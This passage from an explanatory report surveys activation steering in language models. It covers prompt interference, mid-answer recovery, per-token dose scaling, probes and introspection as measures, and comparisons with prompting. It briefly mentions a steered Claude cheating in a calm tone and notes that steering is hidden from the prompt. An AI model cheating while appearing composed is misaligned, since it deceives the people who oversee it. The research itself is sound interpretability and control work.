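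To test the direction for extraversion, the researchers gave the model ten statements, five suited to an extravert and five to an introvert, and asked it to choose the five that described it best. As the dose rose from −0.4 to 0.4, the choices shifted from introverted to extraverted in unequal steps. Larger doses produced gibberish. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model chose extraverted statements at every dose, so steering had no visible effect.

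The vector may still have been acting on the probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering and examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, and a character description could work the same way. Suppose the strongest negative dose lowers the log-odds of an extraverted choice by 3. Without a description, this could lower the probability from 50% to 5%. If the description first adds 8 to the log-odds, the same dose only lowers the probability from 99.97% to 99.3%, and the model's choices look the same. Frising and Balcells recorded the chosen statements rather than their probabilities, so their results can't confirm this.

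They also tested only one kind of character. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while the model could draw on the description throughout its answer, which may have given the description an advantage. In open-ended writing, steering had little visible effect even without a description, although the researchers had no numerical measure of this.

Other prompts interfere less with steering. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, vectors that worked with the original prompt generally still worked, though their effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

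### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also follow the steering at first and then stop. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability and began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the researchers were still steering it.

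The experiment used directions from sparse autoencoder features, and the dose for each direction was adjusted until the models' first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. The new attempt was better in about half of these, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

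Much of this recovery is a reaction to the text the model has already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than a steered model did. But the earlier text doesn't explain all of the recovery, because under the same steering, the model stayed on topic better after its own correction than after an on-topic passage of equal length that the researchers had inserted.

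Recovery seems to be most common at intermediate doses, because a weak dose leaves little to correct and a strong one leaves the model unable to write a coherent correction. The evidence is limited, since even at the dose where recovery peaked, the model recovered in only 1.0% of about 226 answers, or roughly two.

If a model recovers from steering partway through an answer, the level of a graded quantity such as confidence can change while the dose stays fixed. The average level across the answer may then describe neither part. However, the experiments steered models toward subjects unrelated to the question. A model steered to sound less confident still answers the question, so it may have nothing obvious to correct. The study also counted only explicit restarts and would have missed a gradual return to normal.

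Prompts can help a model recover from steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. An ordinary instruction to stay focused could therefore weaken some kinds of steering.

### Setting the dose token by token

Many inputs need no steering at all, and a fixed dose alters them anyway. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, address this with a method they first published in December 2025. It scales an existing steering method up or down for each token. They tested it mainly on reducing toxic language:

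1. They collected 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences to define the direction of steering, and 32 further non-toxic sentences as controls.
2. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and reduced the averages to their five main directions of variation. They used averages because a label on a sentence doesn't show which of its words are toxic.
3. They trained a simple classifier for each layer to tell toxic sentences from the controls. Its output, g, is a probability between 0 and 1.
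4. While the model writes, the classifier scores every token at every steered layer, and the score scales the dose.

For an added vector, the rule is

h ← h + αgv

If the overall dose α is 2, a token with a score of 0.05 gets a dose of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.9 gets 1.8. In this study, h was the output of each layer's attention step, just before the model adds it to the residual stream. The classifiers also provide crude feedback. If steering at early layers has already made an activation look less toxic, the classifiers at later layers give it a lower score, so it is steered less there.

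The table compares this method with a fixed dose of the same difference-of-means vector. For both, the researchers chose the overall dose that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering scores on a knowledge test by more than 3%. A separate classifier measured toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity, no steering | Toxicity, fixed dose | Toxicity, scaled dose |
|---|---|---|---|
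| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The scaled dose left about a quarter to a third less toxicity than the fixed one, and scores on the knowledge test differed by less than 0.2 points. Scaling helps because ordinary text receives little steering, so the overall dose can be higher before it does much damage. In a demonstration that steered models away from bananas, the fixed dose turned the opening of a fairy tale into computer code, while the scaled dose let the story continue.

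If the method's classifiers can't separate the two kinds of sentence, their scores stay near 0.5 and every token gets about the same dose. The method also adjusts the dose according to need, without aiming for a particular level of toxicity. A score of 0.5 means the classifier is unsure whether the text is toxic, not that the text is half as toxic.

To reach a chosen level, a controller has to measure how far the model is from it. Suppose a probe reads confidence as 2, the target is 5, and each unit of dose raises the reading by 3. The right dose is then (5 − 2)/3 = 1, and an input that already reads 5 needs no steering. The MERA method does roughly this, setting the dose by the distance from a classifier's boundary. In the same toxicity tests, it did about as well as the fixed dose in the table.

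Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, use the behaviour of the later layers to choose how far to move an activation. They moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B step by step and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. It changed slowly in some regions, which they call basins, and quickly at the boundaries between them. English and Chinese text occupied different basins. The same dose could move one token's activation into the Chinese basin, leave another's short of it and push a third's too far.

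They therefore set each token's dose to land at the point of slowest change in the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of English web text, this left 6.6% of the next tokens in a language other than Chinese, a small improvement on the 8.2% left by the best fixed dose. Choosing the ideal dose for every token with hindsight would have left 3.9%. Basins also suit switching better than fine adjustment, because the later layers tend to pull intermediate activations towards one side or the other.

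Two other recent methods change more than the distance. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains a small gate that sets the dose at every layer from the current activation, so nobody has to search for the best layer or dose. *IDEEA* (2026) groups activations into clusters and picks a steering direction for each input. This addresses the disagreement in direction that Braun identified, which adjusting the dose cannot fix.

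### How could a controller tell what level it has reached?

A probe is the most convenient signal because developers can apply it to every token as the model writes. But steering along a probe's direction automatically raises that probe's reading, so developers have to check the reading against another measure.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, made such a check for probes of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They steered each model in both directions along each probe and had another model judge which of the two replies showed more of the quality. The judge picked the expected reply 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. For impulsivity in two of the models, however, larger doses did not make the difference easier to judge, so a probe that points in the right direction does not always show how much the behaviour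 has changed.

A judge model scores the text itself, which is closer to what users care about. But it needs a finished passage, so it can correct the dose only between replies, not word by word. It also takes extra compute and has its own biases.

Asking the model how strongly it is being steered would be simpler, and it has some information about this. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026) added the same vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence had the stronger "injected thought". They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence could not raise the model's accuracy. At layer 3, with strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

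This ability is of limited use to a controller. Steering usually works best in the middle layers, but accuracy was close to chance when the researchers added the vector beyond layer 10, and the ability disappeared from layer 15 onward. Comparing two strengths is also easier than reporting one on an absolute scale.

Simple yes-or-no questions are even less reliable. The same model appeared to detect up to 97% of injections when asked whether it had noticed one, but the injections increased its yes answers just as much when it was asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Larger models may do better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, which is still far too rare for regular measurement.

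Numeric ratings look better suited to graded quantities. Martorell and Bianchi had their eight models rate each of the four states from 0 to 9 during conversations. Steering along the matching probe moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 model-state combinations. On average, ratings rose by 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive doses.

However, the ratings often followed the wrong state. Of the four probes, the rating was most closely associated with its own in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Picking a probe at random would be expected to give 8, although a finer test found a slight preference for the right one. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A controller that relied on this rating could change the model's interest while appearing to adjust its wellbeing.

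Asking for a rating also changes what the rating is meant to measure. A rating question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings from before the question, and the relationship was no stronger in larger models. Stated confidence is likewise only loosely related to calibrated confidence.

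A more practical arrangement would combine a judge and a probe. Developers could have the judge score replies at several doses, match the probe's readings to those scores, and then use the probe to adjust the dose while the model writes. They would need to redo the matching for new kinds of prompt, and to read the probe after the steered layer, where its reading depends at least partly on how the model has processed the steering.

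## Is steering a better control than a prompt, and can several levels be set at once?

Anyone who wants a more cautious or more formal answer can ask for one, so steering is worth the extra effort only if it works better than a prompt. A plain difference-of-means vector usually works worse. Vectors trained to imitate a prompt do about as well as the prompt or slightly better, and combining the two can work better than either alone. Setting the levels of several quantities at once is difficult with either method.

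### Other ways to set a level

The simplest alternative to steering is to put a word or number in the prompt, such as "slightly formal" or "formality: 2/7". This works with any model and needs no preparation, but the result depends on how the model interprets the prompt. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who had asked for a shorter text: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

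Developers can also train a model on texts scored for each attribute, so that users can request levels such as "positivity=7/10". In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, SteerLM, from 2023. They credit it with excellent calibration, but it needs labelled data and a round of training. Training also beat steering for risk aversion.

Users can limit the length of a model's reasoning by setting a budget in tokens. A crude method called budget forcing stops the reasoning at the limit and makes the model answer. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to nudge the model towards finishing in time. A small second network uses the model's activations to estimate how much more reasoning would follow each possible next token. The method then multiplies each token's probability by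 the chance that the remaining reasoning will fit the budget, and rescales the results to total 100%. If two tokens are equally likely but have a 90% and a 30% chance of fitting, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The method does this only at the start of each paragraph, so it adds only 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The table shows accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

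| Problems | Full reasoning | Budget forcing | Budget guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.2% (2,226) | 86.4% (1,525) | 90.0% (1,288) |
| AMC | 77.1% (4,156) | 50.6% (1,567) | 69.9% (1,528) |
| OlympiadBench | 61.9% (3,435) | 50.7% (1,797) | 57.8% (1,820) |

Guidance loses much less accuracy for a similar saving, but it does not guarantee a strict limit. Training the second network for this model took 35 hours on eight high-end processors. A budget also has a unit that means the same for every question. The steering strength α has no such unit, and confidence and caution have none in the text itself.

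### A slider for part of a prompt

Zhang and colleagues built a slider that changes how strongly one phrase in a prompt, such as "Be formal", affects the answer. At each step, they run the model with and without the phrase and compute

log p(λ) = log p₀ + λ(log p₁ − log p₀)

where p₀ is a token's probability without the phrase, p₁ is its probability with the phrase, and λ is the slider's weight. They then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. A weight of 0 ignores the phrase, 1 gives the ordinary prompt, and larger weights exaggerate it. If the phrase raises a word's probability from 1% to 3%, a weight of 2 raises it to 9% before rescaling. Steering has the same form in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, so large weights should also favour the most extreme words.

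In their April 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared the slider with numeric instructions in the prompt, using Qwen3-8B, 100 writing requests and 35 attributes. A judging model rated each attribute from 1 to 7, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings at seven settings. A slope of 1 means each step raises the rating by one point. The average slope was 0.61 for the slider and 0.32 for numeric instructions.

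A second analysis, using a different judge, gave slopes for individual attributes. The table shows five attributes on which the slider did much better, then the five on which it did worse.

| Attribute | Number in the prompt | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Immoderation | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Unstable | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Forgiving | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Active | 0.51 | 0.48 |
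| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Agreeable | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |

Most of these gains are for unpleasant traits that a chat model normally avoids, and most of the losses are for pleasant ones. Perhaps the model is already friendly, so asking it to be friendly hardly changes its probabilities and leaves the slider little to amplify.

The slopes are weaker evidence of fine control than they seem. The test used seven settings, from λ = −10 to λ = 10 in steps of 3.3, and the effect levelled off at about 3.3, the fifth setting. A control with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6 would have a slope of 0.86 despite offering only three levels. The slider that users received runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, so its whole range fits between the test's fourth and fifth settings. The test therefore shows that the slider is stronger than a number in the prompt,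 but not that the slider's seven settings are evenly spaced. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

Twelve people then tried to reproduce target texts, each with four specified properties. They matched 3.61 of the four on average with the sliders and 3.31 by prompting alone. The tool also highlighted the words each slider had affected and displayed a history of drafts, so the sliders may not account for the whole difference.

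### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt also changes a model's activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how in *Steer Like the LLM*. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction and subtracted these activations from the original ones. The difference at each token is the instruction's effect. It was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic, and almost absent at some other tokens. An ordinary steering vector, by contrast, has the same strength at every token.

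Their method, published in May 2026, learns to reproduce the uneven pushes:

h ← h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Here v is the trained direction, w and b are trained weights that determine how strongly to steer based on the current activation, and α still sets the overall strength. In the version that worked best on personality traits, training makes the steered activations match those the prompt produced. Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on coherent replies in which the prompt had succeeded, which may explain how the method can outperform the prompt it copies.

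Comparing methods fairly is difficult because, with each one, a stronger effect can mean lower-quality text. Suppose one method reaches a trait score of 90 with a coherence of 50, while another reaches 70 with a coherence of 85. The first has the higher trait score, but the second might also reach 90 at a larger dose and remain more coherent than the first. If researchers compare each method at its "best" dose, the winner can depend on how much loss of coherence they accept.

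Heyman and Vandeputte therefore compared the methods at equal coherence. For each method, they searched for doses that put coherence just above and just below the target, then interpolated between the scores at those doses. For example, if a method scores 60 at a coherence of 84 and 80 at a coherence of 76, its interpolated score at a coherence of 80 is 70. The table shows each method's score out of 100 at the same coherence as prompting, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

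| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation with equal pushes, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation with varying pushes, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with equal pushes, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying pushes, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

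The full method works about as well as the prompt in the Llama models and clearly better in Qwen. Varying the push from token to token helps a lot when steering at one layer, but little when steering at every layer. Most of the improvement over a difference of means therefore comes from learning from the prompt's activations and from using every layer.

The coherence level matters as much as the method. In Qwen, the difference of means scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80, compared with 71.6 for the prompt, but it scored less than half that 74.8 at the prompt's own coherence. The comparison measures how strongly each method can bring out a trait, so it doesn't show whether halving the steering strength would halve the trait's expression.

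AxBench covers a much wider range, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. Its score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, fluency and relevance, so one low rating pulls the whole score down. Imitation at all layers scored 0.871 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 in the 9-billion one. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075, and a difference of means scored 0.178 and 0.322. Imitation beat prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers were also noticeably less relevant. AxBench does not hold quality equal across methods, so its scores don't show which method would do better at the same quality.

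Prompts worked better than steering for some formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these instructions when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone, though the two rates were much closer in three other models. Some of the instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector made for "several sections" cannot specify whether to write two or three. Adding imitation steering at one layer to the prompt raised success rates in all four models, from 62–86% with the prompt alone to 83–93%, while coherence fell by up to 6 points.

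### When one control moves another

If the steering vectors for confidence and formality overlap, changing a model's level of one also changes its level of the other. For example, if both vectors have a length of 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, a step of 1 along the confidence vector also moves the activation by 0.5 along the formality vector.

A developer can cancel this by adjusting both doses. To move 2 units along the confidence vector and none along the formality vector, the developer adds 2.67 units of confidence and subtracts 1.33 units of formality. The combined push has a length of 2.3, only slightly more than 2. With a similarity of 0.9, however, the doses become 10.5 and −9.5, and the combined push has a length of 4.6. Separating two closely related properties can use up much of the range before collapse. Even perpendicular vectors may interfere, because later layers can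 combine their effects.

Properties can also interfere with each other when they are set by prompts instead of vectors. In January 2026, Labroo and colleagues asked three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write texts that showed one of six properties at a level from 0 to 4. They then asked for two properties at once, choosing pairs that ought to be independent, such as humour and persuasiveness. Another model compared the texts two at a time, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the requested and judged order. The table shows this correlation for stories, first with one property alone and then with the second property set to a random level each time.

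| Property (paired with) | Llama, alone | Llama, paired | Gemma, alone | Gemma, paired | Qwen, alone | Qwen, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
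| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Adding a second instruction lowered every correlation, by between 0.02 and 0.63. The main cause seems to be the presence of the second instruction rather than changes in the level it sets. When Labroo and colleagues varied humour but kept persuasiveness fixed, Llama's correlation for humour still fell from 0.81 to 0.36.

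The high correlations for single properties are consistent with the shallow slopes Zhang and colleagues found for numeric prompts, because a rank correlation measures only the order of the texts. With one attribute at a time, the slope was 0.45, so raising the number in the prompt from 1 to 7 increased the rating by only about 2.7 points.

The slider also suffered from interference between attributes. Its slope was 0.74 with one attribute, 0.71 with two and 0.43 with three, while the slope for numeric prompts fell from 0.45 to 0.31 and then 0.26. The slider lost less of its slope than the prompts did with two attributes, but both had lost about 42% with three. The comparison is rough because the sets of one, two and three contained different attributes.

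In a small test, Xu and Sheng (2026) found that vectors worked better than a system prompt for mixed styles, but not for single ones. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, they wrote style vectors into the weights of Llama 3 8B, so that each layer's output along the style direction grew by a chosen factor. The edited model showed a single style in 95% of answers, compared with 99% for a system prompt. For mixed styles, a system prompt scored 75%, while adding two vectors scored 95% for pessimistic poetry and 92% for poetry with emoji. The judge only checked whether the style was present, so the test doesn't show whether each style had the intended strength.

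### Fitting vectors in sequence

If one vector changes the activations at an early layer, a second vector made from ordinary activations may no longer fit at a later layer. Hoppe and colleagues addressed this in their personality sliders by fitting the vectors one after another:

1. They train a probe for the first trait on ordinary activations and use its direction as the first vector.
2. They steer the model with this vector at random strengths and record the activations at a later layer.
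3. They train the probe for the second trait on a mixture of these activations and ordinary ones.
4. They repeat this for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors active.

The earlier doses vary at random during training, so each new probe must learn a direction that works at any of those doses. The resulting vectors overlapped much less than separately trained ones, where the vectors for extraversion and openness, for example, were highly similar.

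In Llama 3 8B, the researchers tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Vectors at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

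Fitting in sequence moved all three traits much further and did less damage, though perplexity still rose by 46%. The choice of layer mattered just as much, since vectors at random layers had almost no effect on neuroticism and moved extraversion the wrong way. The table covers only one personality profile, with doses chosen for a strong effect, so it doesn't show that users could set three intermediate levels independently. Hoppe and colleagues also warn that the safe dose for each trait shrinks as more traits are added. Changing an early vector would probably require refitting all the later ones.

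### Which control to use

The choice often depends on what access the user has to the model. Users of a commercial model can usually change only the prompt, but the decoding slider requires the probabilities of all possible tokens, and steering requires the model's activations. The slider also requires one run of the model per attribute plus two more, so controlling three attributes takes five runs for every token, although these can be done in parallel.

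Preparation effort varies just as much. A difference of means can work with 50 examples, whereas for each trait Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 positive replies and Hoppe and colleagues used about 10,000 labelled texts. Imitation steering also needs a prompt that already works. Xu and Sheng had to tune the strength of their edit closely, because the style appeared in only 45% of answers at a strength of 1.0, while the best strengths were between 1.1 and 1.4.

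Anyone who sees a prompt can easily read and change a number in it. A steering vector doesn't appear in the prompt, and its effect may not be obvious from the text, as when Claude cheated in a calm tone. Zhang and colleagues made their sliders easier to inspect by highlighting the words each one encouraged or discouraged. When they changed a slider, the probability of highlighted words moved in the predicted direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for other words.

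System prompts take up space in the context, and Xu and Sheng argue that these prompts lose influence in long conversations. A steering vector is added at every token, so its effect doesn't depend on the model attending to an old instruction. Later prompts can still weaken that effect. In one case, a character description hid the effect of steering extraversion.

Side effects are another reason to prefer a prompt for demanding roles. Xu and Sheng's edits lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by about 3.4 points in both models tested, while other scores fell by at most 1.3 points. The edits also did not make a model convincing as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids, because a style vector adds no expertise. Xu and Sheng did not run the same tests with system prompts, which may have side effects of their own.

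People's preferences also depended on the task. Of the twelve participants in the slider study, eight often preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks, and eleven preferred sliders for writing where style mattered.

For many graded properties, the best approach may be to set the content and approximate level with a prompt, then correct the remaining error with a small dose of steering. The effects of prompts and steering can add up, so the correction might need only a dose that does little damage. The gains from combining the two on formatting instructions are encouraging, but Heyman and Vandeputte used a single dose and scored each instruction only as followed or not.
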